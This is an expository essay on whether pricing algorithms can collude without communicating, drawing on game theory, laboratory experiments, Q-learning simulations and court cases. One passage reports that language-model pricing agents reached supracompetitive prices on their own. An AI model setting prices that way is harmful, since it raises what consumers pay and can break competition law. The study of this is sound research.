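# Communication and Price Transparency as Limits on Collusion by Pricing Algorithms

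## What sellers need in order to collude

Collusion is conduct by which competing sellers keep their prices above the competitive level. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can see each other's prices. They earn little if both charge just above the cost of their fuel, and much more if both charge what a single owner of the two stations would. But either station could then draw customers from the other by cutting its price by a cent. Whether the high price lasts depends on how each station expects the other to respond to a cut.

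Many sellers now let software set their prices. In German petrol retailing, margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites this finding, by Assad and colleagues, as part of the evidence that pricing software raises prices in practice. Such a rise requires no meeting or phone call between sellers. In the extreme case, full algorithmic collusion, pricing programs would reach and hold a price at or near the one a monopolist would choose, without people agreeing to it or instructing them to. What prevents today's software from doing this is disputed. Programs may first have to exchange signals or work out each other's strategies. Seeing each other's prices may be enough, or the obstacle may be the amount of data and time that learning takes. Such a condition is a bottleneck if collusion is only partial,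 or does not occur, without it.

In explicit collusion, sellers communicate to agree on prices, which competition law forbids. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high by watching and reacting to each other, with no agreement or message. Both may lead to the same prices. *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), by the French and German competition authorities (the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt), explains that in Europe a breach requires some kind of communication between companies, and that each company may otherwise adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, remarks that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, and that lawyers might do better to call it tacit coordination.

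### Settling, noticing and punishing

To collude, sellers must settle on a price, notice when one of them charges less, and punish the price cut by lowering their own prices, so that undercutting is unprofitable. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for the punishment: the loss must be large enough to deter cheating, and carrying out the threat must be in the rivals' own interest once someone has cheated. A return to ordinary competition always meets the second condition, because no seller can gain by being the only one to stay out of a price war, but it may be too mild to deter anyone.

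Theory explains least about how sellers settle on a price. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) analyzes a game with two sellers and only three possible prices, and lists all 101 equilibria, meaning pairs of pricing rules that neither seller would gain by abandoning alone. Both sellers end up at the low price in 28 of them, the middle price in 48 and the high price in 25. The mathematics gives no basis for choosing among these equilibria. Human sellers may settle on a price by converging on a round number, following the market leader or talking.

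Communication mainly helps sellers start colluding, since a seller can tell a rival which of the many possible arrangements to adopt. It can also help later, by letting a seller explain that a low price was a reaction to changed conditions and not a betrayal. Transparency mainly helps keep collusion stable, because sellers can punish a rival for breaking the arrangement only if they detect it.

Ivaldi and colleagues point out that when every firm makes a standard product with standard technology, anyone can work out the monopoly price, even if nobody can see what the others produce or sell. Such firms would find it easy to coordinate on a price but hard to enforce it. With differentiated goods, the reverse may be true. Firms may see every move their rivals make but be unsure whether a Christmas promotion, for example, breaks the understanding.

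### How long a price cut can stay hidden

The stability half of the problem has a simple model, and the model gives a number. Suppose $n$ sellers offer the same product at the same cost. At the collusive price they earn a total of $\pi$ per period and split it evenly. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, says how much a seller values next period's profit compared with this period's. A seller that sticks to the collusive price for ever earns

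$$\frac{\pi}{n}\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{\pi}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

Now let one seller undercut the rest by a hair, and let the others take $T$ periods to notice. Until they do, the cheater has the whole market:

$$\pi\,(1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{T-1})=\pi\cdot\frac{1-\delta^T}{1-\delta}.$$

After that a permanent price war wipes out everyone's profit. Sticking to the price pays if the sum for loyalty is at least as large as the sum for cheating. The terms $\pi$ and $1-\delta$ cancel, which leaves $1/n \ge 1-\delta^T$, or

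$$\delta^T \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the condition for collusion separately for $n$ sellers who react after one period and for two sellers whose prices stay fixed for $T$ periods. With a lag of one period, the discount factor must be at least 1/2 for two sellers and at least 2/3 for three. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each has a smaller share of the profits to lose in a price war and more customers to gain by undercutting the others.

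With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, equivalent to an interest rate of a little over 5%, collusion can survive a lag of at most $\ln(1-1/n)/\ln 0.95$ years.

| Number of sellers | Least value of $\delta^T$ | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | about 13.5 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | about 8 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | about 2 years |
| 100 | 0.99 | about 10 weeks |

With a yearly discount factor of about 0.95, the threat of a price war would keep two sellers from undercutting each other even if a cheater could take the entire market for thirteen years before the other responded. If every seller reacts within a day, the same discount factor lets about 7,000 sellers hold the monopoly price.

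In the simplest model, even 7,000 shops could sustain collusion, which nobody expects in practice. The difficulty must therefore lie mostly in what the model leaves out: settling on a price, telling whether a rival cut its price or sales fell by chance, and learning to collude at all. Pricing software lets sellers react faster, but this adds little where collusion would be stable even if they took years to react. Speed matters more where rivals compete less often. The US government has used this to discourage collusion by buying vaccines in bulk, which makes each contract more valuable to win and delays the next chance to retaliate.

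### What makes the simple model so forgiving

The model assumes that products and costs are identical, the number of sellers is fixed, demand is steady, and a price war never ends once it starts. It also assumes that sellers eventually learn for certain if one of them has cheated. Above all, it assumes that they already share a price and a rule for defending it.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studies a market with two sellers, no costs, whole-number prices and 60 buyers who each pay up to 4. At a price of 4 each seller earns 120 per round, and one that drops to 3 takes every buyer and earns 180. If the punishment is a price of zero for ever, a discount factor of 1/3 is enough to deter this. The threshold is below 1/2 because the smallest possible undercut reduces the margin by a quarter. If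 the punishment is a single round at a price of 1, after which both return to 4, the sellers need a discount factor of 2/3. Entry also raises the threshold. In the two-seller model, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if an outsider enters in half of all periods and sells at cost. Fluctuating demand raises it too, because undercutting is more profitable in a boom.

These thresholds apply per period, though, and a seller that reprices daily has a daily discount factor of about 0.9999, well above them.

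Noisy demand makes cheating hard to detect. In a version of Green and Porter's model that Ivaldi and colleagues present, each seller sees only its own sales, and in some periods demand vanishes. A station with no customers can't tell whether drivers stayed at home or its rival cheated by cutting its price. If the station never retaliated, the rival could cheat without being punished. So it has to start a price war after every period without customers, even when nobody has cheated. The sellers do best by making these wars just long enough to deter cheating. Their average profit is then $1-2\mu$ times the collusive profit, where $\mu$ is the probability that demand vanishes in a given period. If that happens one period in ten, the sellers keep about 80% of the collusive profit, losing ten points to the missing customers and another ten to the price wars. Provided the sellers are patient enough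 to collude at all, more patience does not recover this lost profit, but better information does.

### Who sees the prices

Transparency can be on the seller side or the buyer side. Seller-side transparency is how quickly and accurately sellers can see each other's prices and market conditions. Buyer-side transparency is how easily shoppers can compare sellers' prices. A trade association that privately circulates its members' prices raises only seller-side transparency. A public price board or comparison app raises both, because both shoppers and rivals can read it.

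Collusion depends on what each seller can infer about its rivals' behavior, whatever form the data take. In a perfectly steady market, a fuel station can tell from a fall in its own sales that a rival has undercut it, even without seeing posted prices. In an unsteady market, figures for individual firms are more informative than industry averages, but even detailed figures stop being useful if they arrive late.

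Price transparency for buyers helps them find the cheapest seller, which rewards sellers who cut prices. The Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt therefore list transparency for companies and transparency for consumers as separate factors that affect collusion. They expect more transparency for companies to make collusion more stable, but call the effect of transparency for consumers ambiguous, because informed shoppers make both undercutting more profitable and price wars more damaging to sellers.

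### Programs that set prices

Different kinds of pricing software handle the three tasks differently. The oldest kind responds to rivals' prices by a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as matching the cheapest rival nearby. It can notice and punish price cuts very well, but settling on a price is up to whoever wrote the rule.

A learning program revises its own pricing rule based on results. Normann and colleagues cite a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach in which 27% of firms selling repricing software said that their algorithms learn by themselves. Learned rules are less distinct from hand-written ones than this suggests, because a program can learn a rule that a programmer could have written in a few lines. In the 60-buyer market, the program that Normann and colleagues trained learned to charge 4 as long as both sellers had just charged 4, to answer any undercut with a price of 1, and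 to go back to 4 once both had charged 1.

Most of the laboratory evidence on learning programs comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has proved in each situation. The "situation", or state, is usually the set of prices that all sellers charged last time. After each round the program updates one entry. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, give the rule in its standard form:

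$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

$Q(s,p)$ is the entry for charging price $p$ in state $s$, $\pi$ is the profit the program just earned, and $s'$ is the new state. The last term is the highest entry in the new state, multiplied by the discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the new experience changes the old entry.

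Suppose a program in the 60-buyer market tries a price of 3 after a round in which both sellers charged 4. It earns 180. Let the entry for this move stand at 2,000, and let the best entry for the state that follows stand at only 1,900, because the rival has tended to answer such cuts. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, the new entry is

$$0.85\times 2{,}000+0.15\times(180+0.95\times 1{,}900)=1{,}997.75.$$

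The entry for undercutting has gone down, even though undercutting earned the most that round, because retaliation has lowered the value of whatever follows a price cut. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. Because it corrects one entry at a time, it typically needs hundreds of thousands of rounds.

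To say how collusive the result is, economists measure how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. Let $A$ be what a seller earns on average once the programs have settled down, $C$ what it earns when each seller maximises only its current profit, and $M$ what it earns at the monopoly price. The profit gain is then

$$\frac{A-C}{M-C}.$$

Zero means competition and 1 means full collusion. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive.

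*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses "collusion index" for this profit measure, while *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses it for a ratio of prices. The two measures can differ considerably. In the simulated market that most of these studies share, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. If both sellers charge 1.78, they are 68% of the way to monopoly by price and 87% by profit, because profit rises little as prices approach the monopoly level.

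*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of Q-learning programs in that market. Each program had 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, which gives a table of 3,375 entries when there are two sellers. The average profit gain was 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, stayed close to competitive prices. Short-sighted programs did too. At a discount factor of 0.35 the gain was 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 percentage points of that. On this evidence, programs can collude without exchanging messages, but their prices stay below the monopoly level and fall further below it with each added seller.

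It is less clear whether the programs punish in the economist's sense. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a round, the rival cut its price too. Both usually returned to high prices within five to seven rounds, and the initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and found the same pattern. They then switched learning off and searched for the most profitable deviation, which could last many rounds, against each program's final rule. It raised profit by 17.5% on average. The programs also responded to a forced price rise with a price war. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The high prices are real, but they look more like a habit formed by one pair than a threat that a program could carry into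 another market. This again suggests that settling on high prices matters more than punishment.

High prices can arise even when neither seller threatens the other. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes work by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who paired a well-behaved learning program with one that picks prices at random, mostly high ones, regardless of what its rival does. Prices stay high, and neither seller gains by switching programs.

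The newest kind of pricing program is a language model with a written instruction to set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) contrasts these agents, which keep plans and memory in plain language, with programs trained only to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that such agents reach supracompetitive prices quickly and on their own, and that innocuous-looking phrases in the instruction affect how high those prices go. They found that this is partly due to the models' concern about price wars. A Q-learning program learns the effects of price wars only by going through them repeatedly.

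## The case that algorithms cannot collude fully without communicating

The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues tested did not communicate, and their prices stayed below the monopoly level. Some economists would expect the same of any sellers that do not communicate. They argue that full collusion requires communication, because without it sellers have no reliable way to settle on the same arrangement among the many possible.

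The idea is older than pricing software. In 1969 the American legal scholar Richard Posner thought it "improbable that prices could long be maintained above cost" without explicit communication. Ezrachi and Stucke (2020), two law professors who reject this view, quote him in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*.

Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, disputed the general view among legal scholars that programs could easily collude. Schwalbe argued that experimental economists had found exchanging information to be vital to collusion in markets with more than two firms, and that computer scientists had found cooperation between programs to be neither quick nor inevitable. Programs had learned to communicate with each other, but only in limited ways. Schwalbe concluded that algorithmic collusion was "not a particularly relevant competitive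 concern at present". This was a judgement about how difficult such collusion was at the time, and it does not prove that programs can never collude without communicating.

The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis made the same case in a 2017 conference presentation. Ezrachi and Stucke quote their claim that coordination problems "are hard to solve without communication, even in simple static games".

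Ezrachi and Stucke also count the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel among the sceptics, although Schrepel's published argument is different. *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law* argues that even if algorithmic collusion became common, companies would only be doing with software what cartels have done for centuries, and authorities would face problems of detection and liability that Schrepel expects them to solve. Schrepel also complained that nobody had measured how often algorithmic collusion happens, and reported that a search of a legal database for "algorithmic collusion" had returned no cases. The study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues has since weakened the complaint about measurement for at least one industry.

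### Why talk should matter at all

In the standard theory of collusion, talk plays no role. No court will enforce a cartel's promises, so a seller gains as much from undercutting after a conversation as before it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, point out that the set of equilibria is therefore often the same whether or not firms talk. Talk may still affect which equilibrium the sellers reach. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and bind nobody.

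Fonseca and Normann's experimental market illustrates the size of the problem. Sellers choose whole-number prices up to 100, and all buyers go to the cheapest. If four sellers are patient enough and each expects any undercut to start a price war, every price from 2 to 100 is an equilibrium. That makes 99 candidates, without counting price wars of different lengths.

Buyers also pay the lowest price on offer, so one seller that doubts the others will price high is enough to spoil collusion. Suppose each seller independently has an 80% chance of trying the high price. Two sellers will then both try it 64% of the time, four will all try it 41% of the time, and eight only 17%.

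Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, stress that colluding sellers must share an entire plan, which includes both the price and what each seller will do if somebody cheats. They add that people often miss the best equilibrium even in much simpler coordination games, unless something helps them coordinate. Kühn also gave the 2017 presentation with Tadelis.

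### Silent and talking sellers in the laboratory

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which students play the part of firms for money. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had groups of two, three, four and five choose how much to produce without talking to each other. There was some collusion in pairs, groups of three tended to produce what competing firms would, and groups of four or five never colluded. The paper, published in 2004, gave the field the rule of thumb in its title.

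Fonseca and Normann tested the effect of communication by putting 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers, with no production costs and 300 simulated buyers. For 29 rounds the sellers could only post prices and see what everyone had charged. For the next 24 rounds they could also chat by typed message for a minute before each decision. A monopolist would charge 100 in this market, and competition pushes the price down to 0 or 1. The table shows the average lowest price, which is the price buyers paid, next to the discount factor that collusion requires in theory. In the experiment, the chance of another round after the guaranteed rounds served as the discount factor, and it was 5/6, or about 0.83.

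| Sellers | Discount factor required | Price without talk | Price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 of these markets once the sellers could talk. Groups of four gained the most from talking, since pairs already colluded to some extent without it. In theory, four sellers could have held the price at 100 without talking, but they reached only 6.

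The pairs matter most for the claim about *full* collusion. When they could not talk, they reached about half the monopoly price of 100 on average, and they never both charged 100 in the rounds that Fonseca and Normann counted. When they could talk, both charged 100 in about 60% of rounds.

The silent sellers did try to coordinate. In silent markets of eight, the average posted price was 29, while the lowest price averaged 1.1. Fonseca and Normann attribute this to sellers who posted high prices as a signal, but apparently too few rivals followed. A seller who signals this way loses money because it sells nothing that round.

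The bottom row of the table fits poorly with the theory that talk only helps sellers pick an equilibrium. Eight sellers needed a discount factor of 0.88 to sustain collusion and had 0.83, so collusion was not an equilibrium for them. Talk still raised their price from 1 to 55. Perhaps some students kept their word because they had given it. If so, part of the effect of talk on people would not occur in a program that only maximises profit.

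### Which messages work

Cooper and Kühn studied what sellers have to tell each other to collude. Their subjects played a two-period game in pairs, then switched partners. In the first period, each player earns 60 if both charge the high price, but a player who charges the medium price while the other charges the high price earns 114. In the second period, each earns 120 if both charge the high price, 90 if both charge the medium price and 30 if both charge the low price.

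A player who colludes in both periods earns 180 in total. A player who cheats earns 144 if the low price follows and 204 if the medium price follows, so only the threat of the low price deters cheating. To hold the high price, a pair needs a shared understanding that cheating will lead to the low price.

Without messages, collusion soon collapsed. When players could only state which prices they intended to set, collusion jumped and then collapsed again. Letting them also choose threats from a menu did no better, because they chose punishments too mild to make cheating unprofitable. When players could chat freely before the game, collusion rose, dipped, and by the end had recovered to its early high level. Players who sent a threat harsh enough to deter cheating were 40% less likely to cheat, and those who received one were 26% less likely. A promise to behave made the sender 19% less likely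 to cheat but did not have this effect on the partner.

Collusion was highest when players could chat again between the two periods. This was the most surprising result, because in theory a second chat should ruin collusion. Players would be expected to talk themselves into forgiving any cheating, and a threat that both expect to waive deters nobody. But victims of cheating often berated the cheats with relish, and Cooper and Kühn think this was an easy and effective punishment. Two Q-learning programs have no obvious equivalent to this kind of punishment.

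Firms sometimes announce future prices in public, as airlines have done. Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, tested whether this can replace private conversation by comparing non-binding announcements with open chat. In their market, competition leads to a price of 54 or 55, and the best common price for the sellers is 102. Announcements let sellers coordinate on a high price only when there were two sellers with identical costs. When two sellers had different costs, announcements raised prices, but there was little sign that the sellers were coordinating. With more than two sellers, announcements did not produce collusion. Chat produced collusion in every kind of market the researchers tested.

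These experiments are good evidence that small groups of people need real conversation to get close to the monopoly price, and that fixed menus of messages and bare price announcements are poor substitutes. Language models that set prices can at least write conversational messages, which Q-learning programs cannot.

### The policy conclusion

If sellers cannot collude fully without exchanging messages, the existing law against price agreements is enough. Sceptics argue that sellers who collude through software must have communicated at some point, and that enforcers can pursue that communication. Harrington and colleagues' results fit this conclusion fairly well, because the kind of communication that works best is also the most clearly illegal.

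Ezrachi and Stucke describe two British poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The UK competition authority ruled against them in 2016. In a talk reported by Majumdar (2018), the economist Mike Walker said his main worry was software that carries out an agreement people have already made.

The conclusion has a weakness even if the premise holds. Fonseca and Normann also ran four-seller markets in the reverse order, letting sellers talk first and then stopping them. After the talking stopped, these sellers charged 67 on average, compared with 6 for sellers who had not yet talked. A control group that never talked stayed at 3 to 6 throughout, so practice alone does not explain the difference. A cartel that enforcers break up may therefore go on colluding legally. If it does, courts that estimate damages by comparing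 prices before and after the breakup will set them too low.

Ezrachi and Stucke object to the premise that three or more sellers cannot keep prices high without talking. If that were true, high parallel prices would be proof of an illegal conversation. Courts would have to convict on prices alone, and an innocent firm would have to show that no conversation took place. In practice, courts accept that rivals can keep prices high without communicating. The sceptics can reply that courts may be wrong about how often this happens, a possibility Ezrachi and Stucke themselves raise.

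Many legal scholars think the law would have a gap if the sceptics are wrong and algorithms can collude fully without communicating, but *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) argues that antitrust law can already reach tacit collusion between algorithms.

### From people to programs

The subjects in these experiments were all people, but the sceptics' conclusion is about software. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, a computer science review, largely agrees with Schwalbe and gives reasons why programs might do no better than people. To predict a rival, a program may need a model of the rival's model of itself, and so on without end. To exchange messages, two programs need a common code, which nobody has given them. They may also be unable to commit themselves to cooperation, and they have no norms or institutions to rely on. Dorner adds that most simulated markets are too simple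 to pose the learning problems programs would face in a real one. Ashwin Ittoo and Nicolas Petit have also raised technical objections. Dorner nevertheless sees no fundamental barrier, since people manage to cooperate in many settings.

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, tested this directly. People and Q-learning programs set prices in the same market, the one with 60 buyers who each pay up to 4, and could not send messages. The programs had learned their pricing rules by playing against each other, and those rules stayed fixed when they played against people.

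In markets with two sellers, two programs always colluded more than two people, and a program facing a person colluded about as much as two people. Results were mixed in markets with three sellers, which matter more to the sceptics. Markets with one program and two people were more competitive than those with three people. With more programs, prices rose and could exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced.

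So silence limits collusion less among programs than among people. Earlier tests by Calvano and colleagues also support this. Their four silent programs had a profit gain of 56%, whereas Fonseca and Normann's four silent students earned about 6% of the monopoly profit. The comparison is imperfect because Calvano and colleagues' sellers offered differentiated products, so a price cut did not win every buyer, and their programs learned over far more rounds.

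A sceptic can accept all of this and still defend the argument about coordination. Werner's sellers had only six prices to choose from, against 101 in Fonseca and Normann's market, which made it much easier to settle on the same one. More importantly, programs that learn side by side for hundreds of thousands of rounds find a common arrangement by trial and error instead of conversation. This takes far longer than saying "let's both charge 100" but has the same result. Programs that have not learned together lack this advantage, as the re-matched pairs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. Two firms that buy or train their software separately start in a similar position, and what happens next depends on how long their programs keep learning against each other.

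### A few hours against many years

Ezrachi and Stucke's main reply to the experiments is that laboratory subjects interact for at most a few hours, while real rivals watch each other for years. In that time, firms in a concentrated market develop what Ezrachi and Stucke call "industry awareness". They learn from many small observations how rivals behave and what a price war costs, and this knowledge may take the place of the chat used in the laboratory.

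There is some support for this. In an experiment by Nan Zhou and colleagues that Ezrachi and Stucke describe, pairs of people who could not talk took about 800 rounds to establish collusion. A person facing a program designed to induce collusion took about 400 rounds. Fonseca and Normann's silent phase lasted 29 rounds. At one price change a day, 800 rounds is a little over two years, and at one an hour it is about a month. Experiments with students may also exaggerate the effect of the number of competitors. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more silent collusion in pairs than in groups of three, but the difference was not significant among managers. Harrington and colleagues, whose own subjects were students, call the step from experiments to markets "a precarious leap".

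Sceptics can reply that Zhou and colleagues studied pairs, whereas Schwalbe's claim is about markets with more than two firms. In larger groups, more time without communication did little to produce collusion over the periods observed. When Fonseca and Normann's sellers did not communicate, their prices fell close to the competitive level within five rounds, and the control group of four was still far from colluding after 53 rounds without talking.

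Sellers who seem to collude without communicating may also have talked in the past. One period of talk kept four sellers' prices high after the talk had ended, although the prices did drift down. Long-standing "awareness" in a real industry could likewise come from a meeting years ago that no court ever heard about. An outsider who sees only the prices can't tell whether such a meeting took place.

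Neither side can settle the question with field data on human firms, because researchers know only of the cartels that enforcers have caught. Studying programs is more promising, since a researcher can read their logs and check that they exchanged no messages.

### What would count against the view

If the sceptics are right, programs from different developers that have never interacted should stay near the competitive price for a long time in a market with three or more sellers. If such programs reached the monopoly price within a commercially realistic period, with no way to exchange messages and no common supplier, then a lack of communication would not be what limits collusion by software, even if it limits collusion by people. The same would follow if researchers gave programs a way to exchange messages and prices hardly changed.

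Prices that are high but below the monopoly level are weaker evidence against the claim that algorithms cannot collude fully without communicating. They are consistent with that claim, and the experiments with pairs of people who could not communicate would lead one to expect them. They still count against Schwalbe's judgement that algorithmic collusion was not a pressing concern, because shoppers pay more even when collusion is only partial.

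If the sceptics are right, margins in real markets should rise when pairs of sellers adopt pricing software and rise much less in larger groups. The evidence leans slightly against them, since Werner reports that Assad and colleagues also found higher margins in German petrol markets with three stations. But researchers cannot observe the proprietary software in that study, so the stations may have had the same supplier.

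## The case that visible prices are enough

Sellers who can see each other's prices may not need to talk to collude. If two petrol stations both know that the other will match any price cut within minutes, neither has a reason to cut, and each can work this out alone. Ezrachi and Stucke are the best-known defenders of this view. The law professor Salil Mehra argued in *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller* (2016) that software should collude more skilfully than human managers, because it detects price changes more accurately, responds faster and does not irrationally favor quick profits. A 2017 OECD background paper took up the idea, and Ezrachi and Stucke quote its conclusion that enough transparency and fast enough reactions "could make collusive strategies stable in virtually any market structure".

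### What matching does to a price cut

When four sellers compete in the simulated market that most of these studies use, the monopoly price is 2.05, and each seller earns 0.20 per round at that price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calculates that if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 and the others don't, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08. If the other three match the cut before anyone buys, all four earn 0.12, which is 40% less than at the monopoly price. If they match it partway through the round, the cut is profitable for that round only if it goes unmatched for more than about 36% of the time, or just under nine hours when rounds are daily.

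But in the simple model of collusion, a few sellers could already keep prices high even if they took years to react to a price cut. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the best-known experiments on learning programs, make a similar objection in *Algorithmic Collusion: A Real Problem for Competition Policy?* (2020). They cite the economist Hal Varian's remark that programs might react so quickly that buyers could not purchase anything before rivals matched a cheater's price. They reply that the usual obstacle to collusion seems to be coordinating different sellers in a complicated market, and that faster reactions would not remove it.

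The OECD's paper makes a better argument about errors. It argues that software with enough data would distinguish a deliberate price cut from a mistake or a normal reaction to the market, so sellers would start fewer needless price wars. In the noisy market described earlier, this would recover the tenth of the collusive profit lost to such wars.

Ezrachi and Stucke claim less than the OECD does. They expect tacit collusion by software only in concentrated markets where products are similar, sellers can monitor each other's prices and credibly threaten to retaliate, and neither large buyers nor new entrants can upset the arrangement. They say most markets will not fit this description. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Problems and Counter-Measures* (2017), their note for the OECD, they suggest that software could extend tacit collusion from markets with two sellers to markets with perhaps five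 or six.

The monitoring, at least, is already common. A European Commission inquiry into online retail in 2015 and 2016 found that about half of retailers tracked competitors' prices online, and two-thirds of those used software to do it. The Portuguese competition authority found that 37% of the companies it surveyed used such software, and 79% of those adjusted their own prices in response.

### A predictable rule and a program that learns

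Ezrachi and Stucke distinguish four ways in which software could support collusion. In the first, Messenger, people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In Hub and Spoke, competitors use the same intermediary, which raises their prices together. Only these two involve contact that the law can reach.

In Tacit Collusion on Steroids, each firm writes its own pricing rule that follows rivals' price rises and punishes their price cuts. The firms don't contact each other, but all of them understand that such rules are likely to lead to higher prices. Following rises matters as much as matching cuts, because a rule that only matches cuts will keep prices low as firmly as it keeps them high. If rivals are known to follow increases, a seller that raises its price loses customers only until its rivals catch up. When human sellers can't communicate, the first to raise its price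 may lose a whole round of sales, as students did in Fonseca and Normann's experiment.

Some software vendors advertise this result. Ezrachi and Stucke cite Boomerang, which promoted its product as a way to "put an end to price wars before they even begin". The program that Nan Zhou and colleagues tested against people also produced almost full collusion, but its designer intended that result, so the test is evidence about programmed rules rather than learning.

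The fourth scenario, Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Eye, does not require such a designer. A self-learning program looks for the most profitable price, and in the right market it may arrive at tacit collusion without its owner intending or knowing it. Ezrachi and Stucke presented this as a prediction. They thought programs would be steadier than people because programs have no fear of prison or fines and do not retaliate in anger. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, however, anger at cheats helped people collude.

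### What judges accept

Ezrachi and Stucke take their second argument from the way courts have dealt with silent price rises for decades. Their main example is the Text Messaging case, which a US federal appeals court decided in 2015. The plaintiffs accused mobile phone companies of fixing the price of text messages, which had risen while costs fell. After three years of gathering evidence, the plaintiffs relied mainly on two emails by a T-Mobile executive, who called the company's price rises a price gouge in one and described the latest rise as collusive and opportunistic in the other.

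The plaintiffs lost. Judge Richard Posner, who in 1969 had thought lasting high prices improbable without explicit communication, wrote the opinion. He now accepted that each company might have decided independently that it would be better off with a higher price. On this reading, the emails referred to tacit collusion, which is legal. Posner also doubted that the law should forbid tacit collusion. A seller has to charge something, and if a market naturally drifts towards the monopoly price, a ban would leave firms unsure what they were allowed to charge.

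European courts reason similarly. In 2013 the EU's General Court overturned a European Commission finding that societies collecting authors' royalties had colluded to stay within their national territories. The court found that the Commission had not ruled out that each society had sensibly chosen to do so independently.

Under these rulings, a plaintiff whose only evidence was high parallel prices set by software would probably lose. The rulings are weaker evidence that firms actually keep prices high without talking. The court in the Text Messaging case decided that the plaintiffs had not proved an agreement, but there may still have been one. The case also did not involve software that set prices by itself.

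Ezrachi and Stucke also ask why firms would adopt pricing software if the sceptics were right. Firms whose high prices depended on secret conversations would lose by handing pricing to programs that cannot hold such conversations. Yet petrol stations, a standard example of tacit collusion, have adopted the software. This argument is not very strong, because software also saves labor and responds to changes in cost and demand, and managers can keep talking while programs carry out what they agree, as the two British poster sellers did.

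### Two programs that see only each other's prices

Computer scientists had noticed uncompetitive prices among simulated sellers since the late 1990s, but mostly in markets where two sellers took turns. Calvano and colleagues tested a harder case, in which two Q-learning programs set prices at the same time, choosing from a range that ran from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. The programs started with no information about demand, and their only instruction was to maximise profit. Each could learn about its rival only from the rival's posted prices and their effect on its own sales.

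With a profit gain of 85%, each seller earned about 0.32 per round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. Calvano and colleagues think the brief price wars that followed a forced price cut were crucial to keeping prices high. The later tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cast doubt on that explanation, but not on the finding that prices were high.

With more sellers, shoppers do worse than the falling profit gains suggest, because the competitive and monopoly prices also change with the number of sellers. The last column shows the prices that correspond to the profit gains if all sellers in a market charge the same price.

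| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Profit gain | Price that gives this gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 85% | 1.77 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 64% | 1.66 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 56% | 1.63 |

Shoppers pay about 0.3 more than the competitive price in every row. The profit gain falls mainly because the gap between competition and monopoly grows, rather than because the programs price closer to the competitive level. Huck and colleagues' rule that four sellers are too many to collude fits people well but did not hold for these programs. Collusion also remained substantial when the sellers differed and when demand varied at random.

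So programs can get most of the way to the monopoly price without communicating, at least in a market with two sellers. The experiment is less informative about firms that buy different software at different times, because its programs learned together.

### Sellers that take turns

Timo Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learning programs that take turns setting prices. Each price stays fixed for two periods, and a program responds only to its rival's current price. This makes the learning problem much smaller. With six possible prices, a program's table has 36 entries, compared with 3,375 in the market that Calvano and colleagues used.

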